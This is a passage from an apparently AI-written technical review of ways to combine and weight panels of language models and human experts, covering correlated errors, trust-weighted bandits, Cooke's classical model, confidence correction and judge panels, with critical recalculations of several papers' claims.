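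Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

### Capability and shared origin

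Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

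Kim and colleagues estimated the effects of accuracy and shared origin together. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared base architecture added another 8.

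Part of the effect of accuracy could come from the questions. Accurate models answer the easy ones correctly, which leaves trick questions and faulty answer keys, on which their "errors" would naturally coincide. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flags 5.5% of the answer keys in a set of estimation questions as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error by only 5.3%. But that test used small models, and faulty keys make up a larger share of the errors of models that are rarely wrong.

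Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by capability rather than company. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers grouped models by how often any two gave the same answer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

Shared origin has a smaller and less consistent effect. In one of Chen's tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. In a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

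Even a clear reduction in correlation may do little for a team, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain with a formula. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while cutting each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. A second model from another company is therefore a poor choice if it is noticeably less accurate.

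Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Choosing models by how they write may work better than choosing by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts share by measuring how well a compression program could shrink them together. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. The test for shared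 mistakes was stricter than Kim and colleagues' because it accounted for how often other models gave the same wrong answer.

Voting by majority, groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than equally capable groups. The vote gave no answer unless three models agreed, so most of the avoided mistakes probably became abstentions.

### Signs of a false consensus

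A team can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and this check proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

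Communication between advisors can also create a false consensus. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of models voting for an answer with how often that answer was right. When models answered mathematics questions independently, the vote share underestimated accuracy, because the models that were wrong gave different answers. When models passed answers along a chain on questions about common misconceptions, the vote share overestimated accuracy. The two cases also differ in subject, so they do not isolate the effect of communication. Still, a team that wants to use agreement as evidence should record each advisor's opinion before the advisors see each other's.

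### Learning from a wrong verdict

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study what happens when a program learns from verdicts like these. At each step, the program sees a context *x* and takes an action *a*. Several evaluators, who may be people or AI models, then score the action. They are not advisors on that decision, because their scores come after it, but the scores guide later decisions. The program does not see the true reward *R*\*. Evaluator *m*'s score is:

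*y*ₘ = *R*\*(*x*, *a*) + βₘ(*x*, *a*) + noise

The bias βₘ can depend on the context. For example, an evaluator might score answers about mathematics honestly but approve any answer that supports their political views.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a program which learns to please the evaluators as a group will keep losing true reward at a constant rate wherever the group favours the wrong action. Let μ be the share of decisions on which the aggregate score favours a wrong action, and let Δ be the smallest amount of true reward lost by taking that action instead of the best one. After many decisions *T*, the program's regret is at least about:

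Δ × μ × *T*

A program that does well by the aggregate score must eventually choose the action with the highest aggregate score almost every time. On the share μ of decisions where the group is wrong, that choice loses at least Δ. If the group is wrong on 10% of decisions and each mistake loses 0.5 points, the program loses 500 points over 10,000 decisions and another 500 over the next 10,000. More data does not help, because the program has already learned all it can from the scores.

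The condition printed in the theorem is not quite right, however. It adds up the evaluators' biases towards the action the group favours but leaves out their biases towards the best action. An evaluator who adds 0.3 to every score could satisfy it without changing which action looks best. An average favours a wrong action only when the evaluators inflate its score more than the best action's, by enough to outweigh the true difference between them. The proof assumes that the group favours a wrong action, so the conclusion still holds.

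Estimating reliability from agreement does not solve the problem. In simulations for Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dawid-Skene worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased, began to get worse at 40% and failed at 60%. As in the three-advisor case, the biased evaluators confirmed each other. Taking the median score also failed when 80% were biased.

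The earlier paper addresses this by comparing evaluators' scores with occasional spot checks instead of with each other. Each evaluator has one weight, which shrinks more the further their score was from the result of the check, much as in Hedge. In the simulations, this worked when 80% of evaluators were biased and did little harm when all were honest. But one weight cannot represent an evaluator who is honest about mathematics and biased about politics.

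### CESA-LinUCB

The newer method, CESA-LinUCB, gives each evaluator a trust score that depends on the context. At each step, it works as follows:

1. For each evaluator, the program calculates a trust score *w*ₘ between 0 and 1 from a weighted sum of the context's features.
2. It divides each score by the total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
3. LinUCB, the bandit used in the trust indicator, chooses an action, and every evaluator scores it.
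4. With a small probability, the program checks whether the action was really good. It then raises the trust scores of evaluators whose verdicts roughly matched the result and lowers the others', mostly for contexts like this one.
5. The program averages the evaluators' scores using the weights from step 2, and LinUCB learns from that average as if it were the reward.

If two honest evaluators have trust scores of 0.9 and eight others have 0.1, the two outweigh the others, with 1.8/2.6, or 69%, of the total weight. The spot checks are also efficient, because each one tests all ten evaluators at once.

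Ghasemi and Crowley argue that trusting a liar is worse than ignoring an honest evaluator. For one action in one kind of context, the expected error of the weighted average is:

Σ *w*ₘβₘ / Σ *w*ₘ

Suppose the action's true reward is 0.8, an honest evaluator reports 0.8 on average, and a liar reports 0.2. If the program trusts them equally, its estimate settles at 0.5, and further scores only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong number. If it ignores the liar, the estimate settles at 0.8. If both evaluators are honest and the program ignores one, the estimate still settles at 0.8, but reaching the same precision takes about twice as many decisions.

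This asymmetry holds only if the liars have no weight, but the trust scores in CESA-LinUCB never reach zero. With scores of 0.9 for the honest evaluator and 0.1 for the liar, the estimate is 0.74. If the program wrongly lowers the honest evaluator's score to 0.1, the liar gets half of the weight and the estimate falls to 0.5, so distrusting an honest source does bias the estimate.

A related problem is that step 2 gives each evaluator the same weight whether every trust score in a context is 0.1 or 0.9. The program therefore learns as much from evaluators it has scored as unreliable as from those it has scored as reliable. A safer version would give the whole observation little weight when all the scores are low, or request a check.

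### Ten simulated evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB in a simulation with 20 context features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest, three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed their scores in the other half, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off at about 100. LinUCB trained on the median score had a regret of more than 1,900, and LinUCB trained on the average score did better but kept losing reward. A version that used Thompson sampling, which explores by random sampling, had a regret of about 750.

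Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as an 80% hostile majority, but the five yes-sayers do not mislead the average. The table shows how three actions would score, leaving out noise and assuming that a liar reports 1 minus the true reward:

| | True reward 0.9 | True reward 0.5 | True reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when the three are honest | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average when the three lie | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
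| The same, without the yes-sayers | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Median when the three lie | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Removing the yes-sayers changes the average scores but not their order. The worst action ranks first because three liars outnumber two honest evaluators. With only one liar, the average would rank the actions correctly however many yes-sayers there were, although adding yes-sayers would shrink the differences between scores, which would then take longer to detect. The median is more vulnerable to yes-sayers because they fill the top half of the list, so the result depends on the highest score among the other evaluators.

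The simulation also barely tests the paper's main idea. Ghasemi and Crowley say that the method can recover the truth even when no evaluator is reliable everywhere, but two of the ten evaluators in this test were reliable everywhere. A program with one weight per evaluator, like the one in their earlier paper, could have found those two and ignored the rest, but the comparison does not include one. The recorded weights are also inconclusive. The honest pair held 60% to 80% of the total, while the part-time liars had about as little as the yes-sayers. If the program had learned when the part-time liars were honest, their weight should have risen clearly in those contexts. A better test would use evaluators who are each honest in a different part of the context space.

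Another useful comparison would be with a program that learns from the spot checks alone. In one experiment, the program made 5,000 decisions, so checking 5% of them would give about 250 results. Learning rewards directly would divide these among five actions, leaving about 50 results to learn each action's 20 weights, while learning trust would use all 250 for each evaluator's 20 weights. This is good reason to expect the evaluators to help, but the comparison is needed to measure how much.

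All the evidence for CESA-LinUCB comes from simulated evaluators, whose behaviour follows a boundary simple enough for the trust scores to represent. Real panels may also lack a reliable minority. On 27 of Manrique and colleagues' 305 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right, and on five of those 27, no model was right.

### How many spot checks are enough

In the simulation, the method did badly when the program checked fewer than 1% of decisions and improved sharply as that share rose to 5%. Checking more than 5% helped little. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that checking 5% of decisions may be enough in practice.

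The number of checks probably matters more than the percentage of decisions checked. A clinic that makes 200 decisions a month and checks 5% of them would get ten results a month, so it would need more than two years to collect 250. By then, the AI supplier may have replaced the model. If the 250 checks are split evenly among ten kinds of case, each kind gets 25. For an advisor who is right 80% of the time, the accuracy estimate for each kind would then have a standard error of 8 percentage points.

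The paper's theory gives no guidance on the right number, because its bound on regret leaves out the checking rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is:

√(*T* × *d*ᵥ) + *d*√*T*

Here *d* is the number of context features and *d*ᵥ measures how complicated the boundary between honesty and lying can be. The first term is the loss from learning whom to trust. The proof in effect assumes that a label arrives after every decision, but the program gets a label only when it makes a check. With a checking rate of *p*, it has about *pT* labels after *T* decisions, and the usual argument would give a first term closer to √(*T* × *d*ᵥ/*p*). At a rate of 5%, this is about four and a half times the printed term. The printed bound can't hold without this correction, because it would guarantee success even if the program never checked anything and so never changed its trust scores.

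Random checks can also miss rare but important cases. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction comes up once in 1,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions it will occur about ten times, and if the team checks a random 5% of decisions, there is a 60% chance that it checks none of those ten. The program may then apply trust it learned from routine prescriptions to the cases where its evaluators are least reliable. Checking every such interaction would add only about ten checks to the 500 already planned, if the team knows in advance which cases to look for.

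The checks must also be independent of the evaluators' mistakes. The guarantee proved in the earlier paper assumes that honest evaluators match the checks better than biased ones do. In simulations, the method tolerated random errors in the checks, but errors shared with the evaluators are a bigger problem, as with the trust indicator's rewards. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

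Some claims are also much easier to check than others. The earlier paper relies on simple rules written by hand, such as a penalty for stepping into lava in a small simulated world, which Ghasemi and Crowley call its main limitation. An evaluator who is honest about everything the rules cover but biased about everything else would pass every check.

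## Weighting a panel of language models by test questions or by results

A team that can't check enough live decisions can score its advisors beforehand on test questions with known answers and give more weight to those that do well. If the team usually learns how its decisions turned out, it can instead adjust the weights as results arrive.

### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in the 1980s, is the best-known way to weight people by their answers to test questions. Risk analysts use it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how much an ice sheet will add to sea level. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method and reviews its record.

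For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts do this for the quantities of interest and for about ten test questions from their field, whose answers they don't know. One test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

Each expert gets two scores on the test questions:

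- **Calibration:** The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is a p-value: the probability that an expert whose percentages were correct would miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did. A low score means that bad luck is an unlikely excuse.
- **Information:** This score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the truth, and calculates Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*). Here *p* is the probability the expert gave to an interval and *r* is the share of the background range that the interval covers. The information score is the average over the questions.

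An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten test questions. Their ranges are centred on the background range.

| | True values in the four intervals | 90% range, as a share of the background range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 46% |
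| Expert B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1/5 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Expert C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1/10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

B gets more weight than A because its ranges are much narrower, and three misses out of ten are only weak evidence of overconfidence. C's ranges are narrower still, but six misses are hard to attribute to chance. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a factor of only a few, so narrow ranges can't make up for very poor calibration.

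The classical model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted combination the highest product of calibration and information on the test questions. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 would remove C, and one of 0.5 would leave only A. The cut-off supports a theoretical guarantee that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe.

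Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using the weights. Averaging their three values instead would be a mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. The true answer to the ground-beef question was 200. Averaging 48 experts' middle values gave 533, but averaging their distributions gave a middle value close to 200, with or without performance weights.

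### The record with human experts

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 on the same test questions used to set them, but this is weak evidence of how they would do on new questions. The quantities of interest would be a better test, but analysts rarely learn their true values.

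Colson and Cooke therefore split each study's test questions, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to compare the combinations. They repeated this for every possible split of that size and averaged the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

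Performance weights had this advantage because they produced narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their distributions were much more informative, but their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The comparison measures success using the same product of scores that sets the weights, so someone who cares more about calibration than about narrow ranges might prefer equal weights.

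A test of the middle values alone is closer to what most decision-makers need. Cooke and colleagues compared two ways of averaging experts' distributions with the usual practice of averaging their middle values. Errors from the usual practice were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from using performance weights. Equal weights therefore reduced error by 32% and performance weights by 39%. The paper gives the second reduction as 65%, which is actually how much larger the errors from the usual practice were. Most of the benefit came from asking experts how uncertain they were and averaging their distributions, which requires no test questions.

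Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about performance weights. Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights from the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

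Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight towards whoever did badly on that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. If the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, the experts get equal weight for how well they predicted the tosses, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%.

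The example is less decisive than it looks because it assumes exactly equal numbers of heads and tails. For scores that add up question by question, leaving one out gives the right result on average over all possible samples, so a test that underrates performance on this sample must overrate it on others. The classical model scores a whole set of answers at once, so this result doesn't strictly apply to it, and the size of any bias is unclear.

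The weights are also sensitive to the choice of test questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Studies like this can support the general method without showing that any particular set of weights is right.

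The differences between experts seem to be more than luck on individual questions. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the median of the shuffled results in about half of the studies, but it was above it in 42 of 49. This shows that experts performed consistently across the test questions, but they may not do equally well on the quantities of interest, especially if those are harder or of a different kind.

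### Test questions for language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapt the idea to language models. They call their method Cooke weighting, but it uses neither the product of two scores nor the cut-off. Each model gives a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. Its score *s* in a subject, such as economics, is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the right answers on that subject's test questions. Its weight there is proportional to:

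e^(τ*s*)

The constant τ sets how sharply the weights favour the best models. Zheng and Zhang normally set it to 1, which makes a model's weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. A single confident mistake can therefore greatly reduce a model's weight. If one model gives the right answers to two questions probabilities of 50% and 50%, its geometric mean is 50%. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has a geometric mean of about 10%, so it gets a fifth as much weight.

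Colson and Cooke reject scores that add up results question by question. If an expert always gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, such a score is the same whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. The logarithmic score is still a reasonable choice for multiple-choice questions, where the four intervals of the classical model don't apply. But the classical model's record with human experts is not evidence that logarithmic scoring works.

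Zheng and Zhang used exam-style questions from MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. They set the weights on 20% of the questions in each subject and tested them on the rest. The smaller panel contained Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The larger panel added four models, most of them clearly weaker. The table shows the share of correct answers.

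| | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.8% | 87.8% | 93.6% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 94.2% | 87.0% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal average of probabilities | 93.9% | 86.0% | 92.1% | 83.8% |
| Weights from accuracy in each subject | 94.1% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 85.3% |
| Weights from log scores in each subject | 94.0% | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.8% |

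The log-score weights made little difference with three strong models on MMLU, but beat majority vote by 3.6 points with seven models on MMLU-Pro. Even so, the weighted panel did slightly worse than Claude alone on MMLU-Pro. The weights mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. The weighted panel never beat the best single model by more than about 0.7 points, although it costs several times as much to run.

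The weighted panel also made fewer confident mistakes. On MMLU-Pro with seven models, 1.8% of its answers were wrong with a stated probability above 70%, compared with 5.0% for majority vote. An equal-weight average did just as well on this measure, so the benefit came from averaging probabilities rather than from the weights. Averaging also lowers a panel's top probability whenever the models disagree. The weighted panel's stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy less closely than majority vote's did.

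### Deliberately bad panel members

Zheng and Zhang also added simulated advisors that answered at random, always chose the same option, or confidently gave wrong answers. Majority vote got much worse as the number of these advisors grew. Weights based on test questions limited the damage. A single weight per model worked almost as well as separate weights for each subject, because the bad advisors did badly in every subject.

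Separate weights should help more when reliability depends on the subject. To test this, Zheng and Zhang combined the three strong models with five simulated advisors. In one version, the simulated advisors were specialists, accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. In another, they were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. These are the results on MMLU-Pro:

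| | Economics, with corrupted advisors | All subjects, with corrupted advisors | All subjects, with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| One log-score weight per model | 84.7% | 94.6% | 89.4% |
| Log-score weights by subject | 88.9% | 97.4% | 94.2% |

Subject weights clearly did best, but the results also show how artificial the test was. The three real models reached only 88.0% alone, and adding five supposedly corrupted advisors raised accuracy by more than nine points. Outside economics, the simulated advisors must have known many answers that the real models didn't. Their failures also followed the subject labels that the method used to set its weights. The experiment shows that the method can find differences that match its categories, but a real model might instead be unreliable on questions that involve long calculations, whatever the subject.

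Separate weights for each subject also need enough test questions. With seven models and only five test questions per subject, subject weights gave 85.9% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.5% for one weight per model. With 50 questions per subject, subject weights gave 87.4%, compared with 86.8%. A team with few test questions should therefore start with one weight per model and introduce separate subject weights only as evidence accumulates.

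In all these experiments, the test questions were a random sample from the same collection as the questions that followed. Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that the weights may not carry over if the test questions are unrepresentative. A company that weights models by their answers to exam questions can't assume the same weights will work for customers' complaints. The complaints may also change after the company sets the weights.

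### Correcting stated confidence from results

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, a paper revised in October 2026, describes a method that keeps learning during use. It needs each model to state its confidence along with its answer, and it needs to find out later whether that answer was right. It works as follows:

1. The program sorts each answer into one of three bands according to whether the stated confidence is in the lowest, middle or highest third of the scale.
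2. For each model and band, it keeps a running average of accuracy and another of stated confidence. When a result arrives, each new average is 96% of the old one plus 4% of the latest value, so the averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so answers in that band.
3. It divides average accuracy by average stated confidence to get a correction factor.
4. If the band has few answers, it blends this factor with one calculated from all of the model's answers. After *n* answers in a band, the band's own factor counts for *n*/(*n* + 100) of the total, which is 20% after 25 answers and half after 100.
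5. It multiplies the model's next stated confidence by the blended factor, with a maximum of 100%.
6. It adds up the corrected confidence behind each distinct answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

In Armstrong's example, a model is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence averages 90%. The factor is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. Before any blending, the model's next answer with 90% confidence therefore counts as 60%, and one with 75% confidence, which is in the same band, would count as 50%.

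A designer might want to punish overconfidence by updating faster after a failure than after a success, but this makes the accuracy estimate wrong even after unlimited data. With equal rates, the estimate settles where the upward moves after successes balance the downward moves after failures, which is at the true accuracy. Faster updates after failures shift that balance downwards. If the true accuracy is θ, Armstrong proves that the estimate settles on average at:

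α₊θ / (α₊θ + α₋(1 − θ))

Here α₊ and α₋ are the update rates after a success and a failure. If a model is right 80% of the time and the rates are 4% and 8%, the estimate settles around 67%. In one test, rates of 2% after successes and 8% after failures raised the average gap between corrected confidence and actual accuracy from 2.9 to 27.4 percentage points.

### Eighteen models writing code

Armstrong tested MARGIN on programs that 18 language models had written for three sets of coding tasks. Prepared tests showed whether each program was correct, so MARGIN could learn from every model's answer. MARGIN started each set with no earlier results. When only one of two models solved a task, Armstrong also recorded whether that model was the more confident, counting equal confidence as half.

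| | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident model was right, before correction | 46.5% | 49.9% | 42.4% |
| More confident model was right, after correction | 81.7% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| Chosen program was right, before correction | 94.5% | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Chosen program was right, after correction | 95.3% | 92.3% | 27.9% |

On BigCodeBench, the hardest set, trusting the more confident model was worse than choosing at random. Models that stated higher confidence on average also tended to pass fewer tests. Among the nine models that ran on cloud services, the more confident model was right 45.7% of the time, but the margin of error includes 50%, so it is less certain that trusting it was worse than chance.

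Correcting the confidence raised the accuracy of the chosen programs by 4.3 points on MBPP and 14.0 on BigCodeBench, while the change on HumanEval could be due to chance. These gains depend partly on the rule for breaking ties. Without correction, the leading answers tied on 60% to 79% of tasks, and the selection program took the first model on a fixed list. If it broke ties at random, correction would raise accuracy by 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench.

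However, uncorrected confidence is a weak baseline, since it was nearly useless for comparing these models. Armstrong does not claim that the panel beats the best single model, and did not test choosing the model with the best recent record, which might do about as well. If a model always states 90% confidence, its corrected confidence is its recent accuracy. The confidence bands also seem to add little, because a version with one band had nearly the same calibration error in most tests. Much of MARGIN's gain may therefore come from learning each model's overall reliability rather than recognising which of its answers to trust.

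The vote may not matter much either. The program treats two answers as the same only if their code matches almost character for character. Correct solutions written in different ways therefore count as separate answers, and the program often just chooses the single answer with the highest corrected confidence.

### When the questions change

To test how well the corrections adapt, Armstrong let MARGIN and five other correction rules learn from nine models on one set of questions, then switched them to another set. The rules kept what they had learned and continued to receive results for every model. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. Online Platt scaling, which corrects each model's confidence with an adjustable S-shaped curve, had the lowest error of the five alternatives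 in every test.

| | No correction | MARGIN | Online Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| MMLU science to MMLU-Pro business | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics to competition problems | 26.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| HumanEval with stricter tests | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MBPP with stricter tests | 18.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

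MARGIN was clearly better than all five alternatives after both changes to BigCodeBench, and better than four of them after the change to MMLU-Pro. Most of the other comparisons were inconclusive.

Much of MARGIN's lead over the other rules probably comes from how quickly it discounts old answers. Three of the alternatives used each model's last 200 answers and had errors between 38 and 44 after the changes to BigCodeBench. Each model gave only about 130 usable answers on BigCodeBench, so these rules were still counting results from the easier tasks when the test ended. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates so that its memory was also about 200 answers, its error rose to 47 and 44. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dividing accuracy by confidence is a better correction than the others.

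Fast forgetting can also raise error when there is nothing outdated to forget. When the rules started directly on BigCodeBench, the three with a 200-answer memory and online Platt scaling all had lower errors than MARGIN, by 4 to 9 points. A short memory suits a team that expects frequent changes, but a team with stable work would do better with a longer one.

### Feedback on the chosen model only

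Running tests on 18 programs takes little effort, but a team may be able to check only the answer it uses, which is called bandit feedback. Armstrong simulated this by giving the nine models full feedback on the earlier questions and then updating only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each new question. MARGIN's calibration error rose from 13.0 to 46.5 after the change from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, and from 11.9 to 41.8 after the change from MBPP. It tripled to about 9 after the changes to MMLU-Pro and to competition mathematics.

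A rough calculation explains the large errors on BigCodeBench. With 144 tasks and one update per task, nine models would get 16 updates each if the program chose them equally often. Since each update keeps 96% of the old average, about half of each model's final estimate would still come from the easier tasks. The estimate for any model the program seldom chose would be even more out of date.

The other rules also did badly, and MARGIN still had the lowest error. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking models the program did not choose, but did not test this. The experiment measured only calibration error, so it doesn't show how many more wrong answers the team would have accepted.

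This problem doesn't arise if checking one answer reveals the correct one, as it does with a diagnosis.

### Correcting every judge or keeping the best

A team that has a limited number of questions with known answers could use them to find its few best models and drop the rest, or it could keep every model and use the answers to correct the panel's combined confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping every model.

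Li's argument begins with an ideal decider who knows exactly how the judges' errors are related. Adding a judge never worsens this decider's expected result, because the decider can ignore useless votes. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the decider can reverse its verdicts.

To test this with estimated reliability, Li used four collections of paired responses in which one response was known to be better. The panels had between 38 and 174 judges, including language models and specialised scoring models. Li estimated each judge's accuracy on half of the pairs, combined the votes into a probability, fitted a curve to correct that probability, and tested the result on the other half. The table shows the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). A perfect score is 0, and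 always giving each response a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

| | All judges | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Keeping all the judges also beat keeping only the best three on every collection, and only the best ten on all except LLMBar. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 known answers, while the best five judges needed more than 300.

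These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, the correction raised the accuracy of the combined votes in picking the better response from 74% to 100%, and even that of a plain majority vote from 70% to 100%. The curve's only input is the combined probability, so it has no new information about which response is better. After correction, all the probabilities were above 80%, and more flexible curves reached the lowest loss the program allowed on all four collections. Li attributes the last result to memorisation, but a curve that had memorised the fitting pairs would normally do worse on new ones.

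The data probably always recorded the better response as "1" and the worse one as "0", so the curve could learn to answer "1" every time, regardless of the judges' output. This inference from the published figures would explain all these oddities. If it is right, the losses of 0.006 and 0.013 on RewardBench 2 mean only that one curve typically gave the answer "1" a probability of 99.4% and the other 98.7%. Li could check this by randomly choosing which response to call "1" in each pair and repeating the analysis.

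The results before this correction don't have the same problem, because the rule that combines the votes treats "1" and "0" alike. They favour selection:

| | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all judges | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| All judges, weighted by estimated accuracy | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best three judges, weighted the same way | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| Best five judges, weighted the same way | 79.3% | 95.9% |

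This is consistent with Li's theoretical argument, because the combining rule is far from the ideal decider. Like Dawid-Skene, it counts a mistake that related judges share as several separate pieces of evidence. Learning how the errors of 38 judges are related would take far more than the 175 known answers available for JudgeBench. Ranking the judges and keeping the best few is a crude way to limit this double counting, but on these figures it uses a small set of known answers better than weighting the whole panel as if the judges erred independently.

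## Language models that judge their peers by track record

The methods described so far use a separate program to score advisors and set their weights. Many multi-agent systems have no such program, so a language model reads its peers' answers, sometimes with a log of earlier rounds, and decides which peers to rely on.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested how well models judge peers by their track record. In the basic set-up, a model answers a question after seeing the answers of two peers, who act as its advisors, along with five earlier questions and both peers' answers to them. One peer is always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers.

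The log lists the peers' past answers but not the correct answers, so the model has to judge those past answers itself to work out who was right, much like Pescetelli and Yeung's participants without feedback.

### Swapping the peers, and making both wrong

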